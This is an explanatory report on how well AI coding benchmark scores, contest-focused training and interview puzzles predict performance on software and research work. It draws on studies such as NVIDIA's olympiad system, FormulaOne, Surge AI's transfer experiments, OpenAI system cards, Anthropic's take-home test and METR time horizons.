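By September 2026, overall scores on LiveCodeBench Pro were much higher than in 2025. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, in their paper on NVIDIA's olympiad system, report 83.8% for GLM 5.2 and 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one attempt per problem. In 2025, o4-mini would have scored about 46% overall if the three difficulty levels were weighted equally.

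It is harder to say how much of the rise came from hard problems. If a test had equal numbers at each level, a model that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 66.7%, and it would have to solve at least half of the hard ones to reach 83.8%. But the mix varies, and a high score may not include any hard problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for instance, gives results only for the easy and medium levels, on two sets of about 166 problems each. There appears to be no published 2026 result for the hard level alone.

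The earlier result of zero is a poor guide to current systems. At the AtCoder final in July 2026, OpenAI's system solved two problems that none of the twelve human finalists solved, and AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Easier problem sets can no longer separate the best models. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the original LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, on new models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 90.5%, and the top 30 models were within about five points of each other.

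*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 99 LeetCode problems in seven programming languages. Twelve passed more than 90% of their attempts. A third of the problems were hard, so each of those twelve models must have passed at least 70% of its attempts on them, even if all its failures were on those problems. The researchers picked problems on which slow and fast solutions differ greatly in running time, so the choice of method mattered. But all the problems and many of their solutions were public, so a model could have passed by recalling a solution, matching the problem to a familiar type or working the answer out.

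### A familiar method with the hard part left out

Contest problems usually require the solver to find a method. *FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025) is a test that gives models the general method and requires them to supply the difficult details. It contains 120 hard problems about graphs (sets of points with links between some of them) and 100 easier warm-up problems.

In a typical problem, each point in a graph has a weight, and the task is to find the total weight of all the selections of points that meet some condition. For example, a selection might not be allowed to contain four points linked in a ring with no other links among them. A graph with 94 points has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible selections, far too many to check one by one. But every graph in the test is close enough to a tree that a program can go through it in small overlapping groups of points, keeping only a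 summary of the points it has already left behind. A theorem by Bruno Courcelle guarantees that a suitable summary exists for every problem of this kind, but it does not make a practical one easy to find.

For the ring problem, the summary has to include, among other things, which pairs of points in the current group are both linked to the same forgotten point. If another selected point later links to both members of such a pair, it may complete a forbidden ring. Without this information, the program gives wrong totals.

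The prompt helped the models by explaining the general approach and giving three worked examples. A ready-made framework read the input and moved through the graph, so the models only had to write five functions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each had ten attempts per problem. OpenAI's o3-Pro and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy each had one, because they already combine several attempts internally.

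Of the 120 problems, o3, o3-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved one, and Grok 4 Heavy solved none. The models did much better on the warm-up set, so they could use the method when the summary was simple. On the harder problems, they often made a final decision about a forgotten point while its neighbours could still change, or missed some ways a forbidden shape could form across several groups. Some of their programs counted the same selection twice.

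One of the problems shows what a useful insight looks like. It allows only selections that contain no cycle of odd length and no bare path, meaning four points in a row with no other links among them. Tracking odd cycles makes the summary large, but the ban on bare paths means that any selection with an odd cycle also contains a triangle. If it had no triangle, its shortest odd cycle would have at least five points. Among any four consecutive points on that cycle, the only other possible link would join the two ends, since any other would make a triangle. Without that link the four points would form a bare path, and with it there would be a shorter odd cycle, so both cases are impossible. The program therefore only has to look for triangles, and a triangle always appears whole in one of the groups.

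Beniamini and colleagues give this as an example of the value of mathematical knowledge. Someone who already knew the fact could match it to the problem instead of having to discover it.

The researchers attribute the low scores mainly to the depth of the problems. One problem needs at least 15 steps of reasoning that depend on each other. If a solver has an independent 80% chance of getting each step right, it completes all 15 about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁵). At 95% per step, that rises to 46%. A solver that does every step fairly well can therefore still score near zero, and a modest gain in reliability could raise its score a lot. The researchers also expect a human with o3's contest rating to do well on these problems, but they did not measure this.

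The benchmark's later description, AAI's *FormulaOne*, divides the problems into 100 "Shallow", 100 "Deeper" and 20 "Deepest". Leading models at the time did reasonably well on the Shallow problems and much worse on the Deeper ones, and solved none of the Deepest. There appear to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026, but they are so much stronger on other hard problems that it would be unwise to assume they would also score zero on the Deepest ones.

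### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

A drawback of all these comparisons is that unfamiliar coding problems also tend to be harder. Chess allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the rules for moving the pieces are the same in every position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked language models for the best move in 1,500 positions. There were 500 of each kind:

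- familiar positions, each of which appears at least 1,000 times in a database of games between masters
- nearly familiar positions, reached by playing ten random moves for each side and absent from the database
- unfamiliar positions, made by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random over the board, within the rules.

The clearest result concerns illegal moves. These are the rates for two of the newer models, each at its lowest reasoning setting:

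| Model | Familiar | Nearly familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5, also with minimal reasoning, made illegal moves in at least 70% of the unfamiliar positions. A model that had fully learned how a bishop moves should be able to move one legally from any square. These models seem to have relied partly on what normally happens in similar positions. A model that uses a sliding window without checking for negative numbers has much the same weakness.

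The figures for Claude need correcting because the researchers counted badly written moves as illegal. Across the three sets, 14.4% of Claude's answers were badly written, nearly half of its illegal total. For Gemini the share was under 0.5%, so its results are easier to interpret. The overall findings were similar when the researchers used a second notation the models had also supplied for the same moves.

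Move quality is weaker evidence, because some of the positions were evidently harder to play well, whether or not they were familiar. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and scored an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. They compared the models with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Leela never made an illegal move, but its average loss still ranged from 4 to 54 across the sets of positions.

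When GPT-5 was allowed a moderate amount of reasoning, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, to 12, and by 65% in unfamiliar ones, to 299. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the percentage gain was smaller in unfamiliar positions, although GPT-5 wrote about five times as much reasoning there. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But the percentages imply starting losses of about 51 in familiar positions and 846 in unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore does not establish what reasoning does, because the absolute reduction was far larger where the model had less to remember.

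It also does not show how the best current models would do with their full reasoning, since only GPT-5 was allowed more than the minimum amount. The researchers cite evidence that people do not break the rules more often in strange positions, but they did not test people on the positions used here.

### Do experts do anything different?

Human experts also solve problems largely by recognising familiar types. Contestants bring long pieces of prepared code to competitions, and Zheng and colleagues define a knowledge-heavy problem partly by how much such preparation helps. Even their medium problems mostly require contestants to combine algorithms that others invented. If a person who does this is reasoning, it seems arbitrary to call the same thing "pattern matching" when a model does it.

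Whether a problem is familiar or needs a new method also depends on the solver. A model trained on most published problems can solve many coding questions just by matching them to types it has seen.

 

The difference between matching and reasoning is probably one of degree, and testers can measure it by how different a problem can be from familiar ones before the solver fails. On that measure, the models of 2025 and early 2026 differed from people at least in that their ratings varied more from one type of contest problem to another. The illegal chess moves are weaker evidence of the same difference because there is no human comparison. Neither finding implies that the models could not reason at all, since a contestant who solves none of the hardest Codeforces problems may still reason well.

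Interviewers choose coding problems that a prepared candidate can finish in under an hour, and most of these can be solved with a standard technique. A solver that is excellent at recognising familiar types of problem but poor at working out new ones could get nearly full marks, and so could a solver that is excellent at both. It is therefore hard to tell from a high score whether a solver can work out new types of problem.

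## Training models for coding contests, and what carries over to other tasks

A solver that has practised nearly every standard type of problem has little left to work out during a contest. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thinks this helps explain why AI models do better on tests than at work. He compared two students in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The first practises contest programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career.

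Sutskever said that models resemble the student with 10,000 hours, only more so. Developers gather every contest problem they can find, then generate variations to get even more. His comparison amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind.
2. For programming contests, they can train a model on almost everything there is to practise on.
3. Skill acquired in this way carries over poorly to other tasks.

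If all three are true, contest scores will overstate how well a model does at anything else. Sutskever had in mind a failure in which a user asks a model to fix a bug, the model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, the model brings back the first.

The claim about developers' choices rests partly on hearsay. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new reinforcement-learning tasks, and he thinks researchers "take inspiration from the evals" (the tests) without intending to distort the results. Such training could inflate a score even if no test problem leaked into the training data.

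The comparison also doesn't show that practice is harmful. The student who needed only 100 hours has the better career because of a talent they already had, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. Without the extra practice, the other student would be worse at contests and probably no better at anything else. Heavy practice therefore makes a contest result weaker evidence of talent, much as Chollet's argument about efficiency implies, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone a worse programmer. Sutskever separately suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, though he called this the more whimsical of his two explanations.

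### How NVIDIA trained a model for contests

In September 2026 Ginsburg and colleagues at NVIDIA published an unusually full account of such preparation. They started from two of the company's general models, a small one with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large one with 550 billion. The small model went through five steps:

1. **Collecting problems.** The team gathered 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from online platforms, and packaged them with tests and reference solutions. A job candidate who solved ten a week would need 42 years to get through them.
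2. **Generating worked solutions.** A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million solutions with full reasoning. That is an average of about 55 per problem, with more for the difficult ones. In some of them it improved on an earlier attempt.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The small model trained on the whole collection three times.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model then attempted problems from a set of 2,847 with reliable, fast tests. It worked through them in batches of 64, with 16 attempts at each problem, and earned a reward only for a program that received full credit. The team kept the version from after the 39th batch, by which time the model had written about 40,000 programs.
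5. **Refinement during the contest.** The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to guide the next round. It can do this for five rounds, which uses up the IOI's 50 submissions.

The researchers excluded the test problems from the training set and searched it for duplicates, so any gain had to come from practice on other problems.

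### How the reward steers the model

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares the model's attempts at a problem with each other. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass. The passes earn 1 and the failures 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The standard formula subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- for a pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
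- for a failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the text of passing attempts more likely and the text of failures less likely, in proportion to these values. A success counts for more when it is rare, so if only one of the 16 attempts had passed, its value would have been +3.87. NVIDIA used a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the other 15, which changes the values slightly but keeps the three-to-one ratio between a pass and a failure in this example.

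If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every value is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, and the computing used for those attempts is wasted. This is a serious drawback with hard problems, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 independent attempts about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶).

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve occasionally. It cannot reward a method the model never tries. As the model improves, though, it may begin to solve problems it could not solve at first.

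### What the preparation achieved

These are the results with one attempt per problem. The IOI column gives the share of the 600 available points.

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before contest training | 17.6% | 16.9% | 21.7% |
| Small, after fine-tuning | 70.7% | 47.3% | 46.7% |
| Small, after reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| Large, before contest training | 72.6% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
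| Large, after fine-tuning | 74.5% | 57.4% | 50.7% |

Most of the small model's improvement came from imitating a stronger model. When the researchers skipped this fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the small model's IOI score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9% in 30 batches.

The small model scored higher than the untuned large one, which has about 18 times as many parameters, on the IOI problems. It finished only one point behind on LiveCodeBench Pro, with 71.6% to the large model's 72.6%. Someone who saw only the LiveCodeBench Pro scores could not tell that only the small model had trained intensively on contest problems. The two models might differ a great deal or hardly at all on other tasks. Ginsburg and colleagues tested only contests and caution that their findings may not hold beyond competitive programming.

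Refinement raised scores further. With five rounds of submissions, the small model averaged 468 points at the 2025 IOI, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, and the fine-tuned large model averaged 502.

For the 2026 IOI, the team prepared a special version of the large model, using the 2025 problems to choose between options. They fine-tuned it on solutions from another strong model, GLM-5.2, but did no contest-specific reinforcement learning because they lacked the computing power. They also stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast, so it could write more programs in the time available. In the final round it wrote 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200.

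The system ran during the contest on up to 760 GPUs, the processors used for AI. It had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The organisers did not supervise the run, so the result is unofficial. Five later runs with the team's general procedure averaged 521.72 points, and the worst scored 495.0, just below the best human. Chance therefore affected the size of the system's lead but does not fully explain it.

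NVIDIA's account supports the premise that developers can train a model on nearly all the available practice material. Whether the resulting skill carries over to other work is a separate question, and the answer determines how much Sutskever's criticism matters.

### From contest problems to software

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from an earlier NVIDIA project, provides some of the most direct evidence. It describes three models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, that went through several rounds of reinforcement learning on different material. The researchers tested the models after each round. One test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix reported problems in real open-source software projects.

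| Material in this round | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) | Change on SWE-bench Verified (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General requests, scored for how well people would like the reply | +9.2 to +10.6 | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| 9,800 contest problems | +2.4 to +4.1 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Software repairs | −0.4 to +0.4 | +3.5 to +5.6 |

Training on either coding contests or software repair improved performance on that task but hardly affected the other. This is consistent with the two skills being largely separate, at least in models of this size.

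The experiment is a limited test of transfer. The models had already been trained on both kinds of task during fine-tuning, so they may have learned what the two have in common before the contest round began. That round also raised contest scores by only a few points, so there was little improvement to transfer. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the models gained 1.7 to 3.9 points in the same round, but some of this made up for losses in the previous one.

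The first row of the table shows a training round from which the researchers had removed mathematics and contest programming. It still raised contest scores by about ten points, more than twice as much as training on contest problems did. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to shorter, less repetitive answers.

In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a model on successful attempts at various tasks, then tested it on 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems. They trained one version on LiveCodeBench puzzles, each placed inside a dummy software project so that the model had to use the same tools as in a real one. This training did not transfer effectively to real projects. It helped less than training the model to write descriptions of existing functions, a much simpler task set in real code.

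Xie and colleagues explain that the puzzles gave the model no practice in finding the relevant files or fitting a change into existing code. Their other results support this. They trained a small model to locate a function from a description and add a comment to it, which involves no repair. After 500 examples, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. Training on a similar number of actual repairs raised it to only 10.6%.

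A model that starts at 1.8% is failing at basics such as editing a file, which algorithmic practice would not fix. The result does not show what contest training would do for a model that already handles files and tools well.

Gains from training on one everyday programming task can also fail to carry over to another. When a larger model was trained only on software repairs from one collection, its score on repairs rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, but its score on writing software tests fell from 9.0% to 2.8%.

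### From contest problems to mathematics and logic

The results for mathematics and logic are more mixed. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The "base" version had only been pre-trained, and the "instruct" version had also been trained to follow instructions. The training data included 2,000 problems from LeetCode and 10,000 from TACO, another collection of coding problems.

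| Test | Base: before → after | Instruct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 56.4% → 50.8% | 69.0% → 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 10.0% → 6.7% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 1.1% → 0.0% | 24.4% → 22.6% |
| Knights and knaves (working out who is lying) | 17.9% → 13.9% | 10.1% → 17.6% |
| Zebra (logic grids) | 0.3% → 31.2% | 31.5% → 32.1% |

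The instruct version improved on four of the five tests, and the base version got worse on four. The AIME changes mean very little, since each amounts to one problem out of 30.

The base version's losses may be due more to format than to reasoning. After training on code, it often answered other questions in a format that the grading software could not read. Format probably explains its large gain on the logic grids too. Training the same base model on mathematics also raised that score from almost nothing to about 21%, so almost any training that taught it to finish with a readable answer might have helped.

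*Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) reports a similar loss. Reinforcement learning on HumanEval's short coding problems, with extra tests, lowered a base model's score on a mathematics test by 13.8%. The researchers suspect that the model learned shortcuts specific to coding. Like Li and Pan's base model, this one had not had the separate instruction training that commercial models normally receive.

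Training on mathematics can also improve coding. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved results on LiveCodeBench, and that the trained model solved some coding problems that the original had not. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which studied training in six subjects, found that training on other subjects helped much less on difficult tests, including LiveCodeBench, than on easier tests of mathematics and code. Hard coding problems therefore seem to need more specific training than easy ones.

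Several experiments found that training also improved results on other kinds of tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on automatically generated puzzles and tested them on other categories. Training on logic improved results on pattern puzzles by 13.3% and on graph problems by 9.1%. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) fine-tuned models on reasoning from just 1,000 coding questions and reports that they also improved at mathematics.

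Training on the arithmetic game Countdown can help or harm performance on other tasks, depending on the training method and the model. When Li, Pan and colleagues used the game for reinforcement learning, their base model's average coding score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that strong models improved on tests of mathematics, code and science after fine-tuning on long worked solutions to the same game, while weaker models mostly learned to write at greater length. The same study found that scores outside the training subject can fall at first and recover with more training, so an experiment that stops early may report a decline that further training would have reversed.

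A narrow training task can therefore have broad benefits if the model is strong enough and the examples contain reasoning it can reuse. This weakens Sutskever's premise as a general rule about training. But the two experiments that most directly tested whether contest training helps with software found little or no benefit.

### Training on realistic coding tasks

Training on coding tasks unlike contest problems can improve a model's performance on very different tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model had to make a specified change to a real software project. In the other 700, it had to produce something using the command line. The researchers work at Surge AI, which created the tasks, so they have an interest in showing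 that such tasks are useful.

The reward was the fraction of the requested features that worked, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. For example, a program with 3 of 12 requested features working received a reward of 0.25, while one with all 12 working received 0 if it broke an existing feature.

With partial credit, a model can also learn from a hard task even when every attempt fails, because some attempts score higher than others.

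The model trained on each task about once and was then tested on six benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE require changes to existing projects, the Terminal-Bench tests consist of command-line tasks, and SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems that might take an expert up to 400 hours.

| Test | Tasks | Before | After | 95% confidence interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
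| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains could be due to chance. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, for example, represents only four more tasks solved. The evidence is much stronger when the results are combined. Mehta and colleagues estimated an overall gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, counting only one of Terminal-Bench 3 and Terminal-Bench 4 because the latter is a revision of the former. The gain was also statistically significant on the tests released after they had collected the training tasks, so those tasks could not have imitated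 the tests.

Each score comes from a single run or a published result, and scores vary between runs. The untrained model scored 31.0% on DeepSWE according to the public leaderboard but 26.5% when the researchers ran it themselves. They used the higher figure, which makes the reported gain smaller.

To find out what had changed, they examined the untrained model's 83 failures on DeepSWE. Most were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failures left all the existing features intact. The researchers then compared the two models' work on tasks that only the trained one had solved, and found four recurring differences:

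- The untrained model sometimes dropped a requirement. In one task with 20 of them, it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests.
- It tested only the cases its program already handled. Asked to support two ways of writing a function, it supported one and tested only that one.
- It broke things it was supposed to preserve. It stopped a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, partly by deleting two components.
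- It checked its work against its own mistaken assumptions. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and compared the result with data based on the same error.

The trained model avoided these mistakes. When it had to write a decompression program with no reference version to compare against, it first wrote a compressor so it could create test files. Its median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

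These examples all come from tasks the trained model got right and the untrained one got wrong, so they were bound to make the training look good. They are better evidence of how the model improved on those tasks than of how often it now behaves this way. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the necessary knowledge.

Related experiments also found that gains from training carried over to other tasks. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning on software problems raised scores by 7.7 points on new problems from the projects used in training and by 7.8 points on problems from other projects. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a model trained on long office tasks that involved no programming got better at software engineering. Mehta and colleagues, from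 the same group, report that its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The office study attributes the improvement to habits such as keeping track of the goal and checking the result.

If such habits are what carries over, contest problems can teach only some of them. A contest problem has no existing features to protect, and its statement is short enough that a model is unlikely to lose track of it. But it does reward a model for testing its program against the stated requirements when no reference answer is available. OpenAI's o3 learned to do this in training by checking fast programs against slow, simple ones. Contest training might therefore teach part of what the realistic tasks taught, but Mehta and colleagues included no contest problems, so their results cannot show whether it does.

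### Is solving a new contest problem already transfer?

Defenders of contest scores can reply that solving an unseen problem is itself generalisation. NVIDIA's small model, for example, quadrupled its score on LiveCodeBench Pro without training on any of the test problems.

That answers the objection about memorisation, but it is a weaker answer to Sutskever, whose heavily trained student can also solve new contest problems. He questions how far contest skill carries over to other work, and a new contest problem may be quite similar to the old ones.

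*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) measures that distance by pairing each of 64 contest problems used for training with four test problems that are progressively less similar to it, 256 in all. The changes affect the programming language, the story and eventually the algorithm. A model that improved only on the most similar versions would have learned little more than the 64 solutions. If it also improved on the least similar ones, which share few algorithm labels with the originals, it would have learned something more general about contest programming. Finding out whether the improvement extended beyond contests would still require tests on software or mathematics.

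The experiments that go further mostly used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2.7 Code. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that stronger models got more out of narrow training, so contest training may carry over better in the leading models of late 2026. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of contest training in one of those models.

Developers do not have to rely on such transfer. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that if winning contests does not give a model good judgement about software, a developer can add training tasks that require it. Surge AI's results with only 1,700 such tasks suggest that this works, at least for software. The alternative is to find a way for models to learn more from each task, as people seem to, and Sutskever considers this the more fundamental problem.

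Contest problems can also help developers without improving a model's other skills. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes them as a "playground" for working out training methods, because a computer can run and grade a short program quickly. Developers have since adapted some of those methods to real software, where running the code takes much more computation. The SWE-RL project avoided running the code by rewarding a model for how closely the text of its changes matched a human programmer's.

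## Interview puzzles compared with software and research work

Training on contest problems seems to help only a little with software work, at least in smaller models. A model's ability at software or research therefore has to be tested on those tasks. In early 2025, leading models did far worse on them than on interview questions. By late 2026, the gap had narrowed greatly on tasks that a computer can check, but less on tasks that need judgement.

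### What a puzzle leaves out

Suppose a bank wants its app to show each customer the longest run of days in which they spent no more than £500 in total. The core of this job is the sliding-window puzzle, and a programmer who knows the method can write that part in nine lines. The rest of the job is less like a puzzle:

- The request is unclear. Nobody has said whether refunds count. If they do, some days have negative totals and the sliding window gives wrong answers.
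- The new code has to fit into a large existing program. The programmer must find out where the app keeps its transactions, and may discover that some card payments appear twice until they clear.
- Somebody has to decide whether the feature is worth building at all.
- The work may take days or weeks, so an early mistake can spoil a lot of later work.
- The code needs upkeep. A year later, another programmer may have to add a second currency.
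- Tests do not capture every kind of quality. A program can give the right answers and still be badly documented or hard to read.

A puzzle writer settles or removes all of these things in advance, and some are easier to put back than others. A tester can make a task much longer and still grade it automatically. An unclear request is harder to grade automatically because the tests have to assume one answer to the question about refunds.

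### OpenAI's interview questions

OpenAI has used its own hiring questions to help judge a safety risk it calls AI self-improvement, the possibility that models could take over the research that produces better models. It tested o3 and o4-mini on 97 multiple-choice and 18 coding questions from its bank for interviewing research engineers, according to the system card, or safety report, released with the models in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Both models scored near-perfectly on the coding questions, and OpenAI remarked that the test seemed saturated.

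The same card includes tests that are closer to the job.

| Test | Task | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coding questions | Solve 18 self-contained problems | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Internal code changes | Reproduce changes that employees had made to OpenAI's own code | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 published AI research papers from scratch | 18% | 24% |

PaperBench divides its 20 papers into 8,316 items, more than 400 per paper, and graders mark each item separately. A model can score 18% without finishing any paper, so o3's score of 18% is not the share of papers it replicated.

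OpenAI explained the gap by noting that an interview question takes about an hour, while real research takes from a month to more than a year. A working month is about 160 hours, so even the shortest research project takes about 160 times as long as an interview question. The company concluded that strong interview results do not necessarily carry over to longer tasks, and that neither model had reached its "High" level of risk in this category.

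Many code changes are small, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. To reproduce one of these changes, a model has to work inside a large program it did not write and pass tests it cannot see. For the interview questions, OpenAI treated the tests as part of the information given to the model.

Contamination is also unlikely to explain the gap. The questions came from an internal bank, and OpenAI considered them uncontaminated in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published two months earlier, although it acknowledged that some might have leaked online. A test can therefore be largely uncontaminated and still be a poor guide to performance on longer work.

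The score is also imprecise because there are only 18 coding questions. A model with an 85% chance of solving each question would get all 18 right about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸).

The two kinds of test did not always rank models in the same order. In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research model, which was built to investigate questions on the web, scored 79% on the coding questions, lower than o3-mini, but reproduced internal code changes better than every other model tested. OpenAI suspects that o3-mini did poorly on these changes because it followed instructions badly and had trouble with the format for using its tools.

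In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI lists other tests in this category.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic had a similar problem with a take-home test it has given since early 2024 to applicants for its performance engineering team, which makes AI programs run faster. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume, who designed the test, explained how Anthropic's own models kept beating it.

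Candidates had four hours to speed up a program that did everything one step at a time, although the simulated chip it ran on could do many operations at once. They worked in their own editors with nobody watching, and they could use AI. Hume wanted the task to resemble the job and not to depend on a single insight.

The test seems to have worked well for hiring. About 1,000 people took it over a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. One early candidate, who scored far above the rest of his group, later found a workaround for a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the best engineers came straight from university. These are anecdotes, and they cover only people the company hired.

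By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four hours. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and cut the time to two hours. The second version lasted several months.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark for that version in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people conclude the same, but there are tricks for getting around the limit. When Hume told the model what score was achievable, it found a way around it, and after two hours it had matched the best human result.

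That hint was valuable because engineers at work often don't know how much faster a program could be. Opus 4.5 also beat the human results in later runs that used more compute, but Hume does not say whether it had the hint in those runs.

Hume gives these scores, in steps of the simulated chip's clock. Lower is better.

| Model | Working time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, with extra computing | Many hours | 2,164 |
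| Opus 4.5, ordinary session | Not stated; about equal to the best human in 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.5, with an improved setup | Many hours | 1,363 |

The extra nine and a half hours improved Opus 4.5's score by only about 6%. The fastest human solution, from someone with no time limit, was substantially better than any of these. So at the time, people's advantage was in longer work.

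Hume's first idea for a third version was based on a tricky problem from the job, rearranging data on a chip without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 solved that too when given longer to think. Hume thinks the model had plenty of training data to draw on, because engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with this problem.

Hume's next idea, which worked, was a set of puzzles inspired by the video games of the studio Zachtronics, in which the player writes programs with a tiny and peculiar set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and Hume's colleagues could outperform it on the full set. Early results also suggested that candidates' scores matched the quality of their past work.

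The new test is less like the job. Hume regrets this, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Engineers have often already written about realistic problems, so it can be hard to make a test both more realistic and less familiar.

Opus 4.5's failure shows only that this model could not solve these puzzles in late 2025. Its success on the earlier versions did not mean it could replace the team. According to Hume, the engineers still had plenty to do, including difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying code that Claude had written. This work is hard to test objectively in two hours.

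### Tasks that take hours or days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. For o3 it was about 110 minutes.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the chance of success is

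1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

If b is between 1 and 2, a horizon of 110 minutes implies that o3 would complete 65% to 77% of one-hour tasks. But o3 was nearly perfect on interview questions that take people about an hour. This suggests that interview questions are easier for models than other software tasks that take people equally long, although the comparison is rough because there were so few questions.

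Human time is an especially poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between three minutes and 30, although both are tenfold increases in time. Many interview puzzles fall in the two-to-30-minute range, so success on the longer ones is weak evidence that a model can handle a full day's work.

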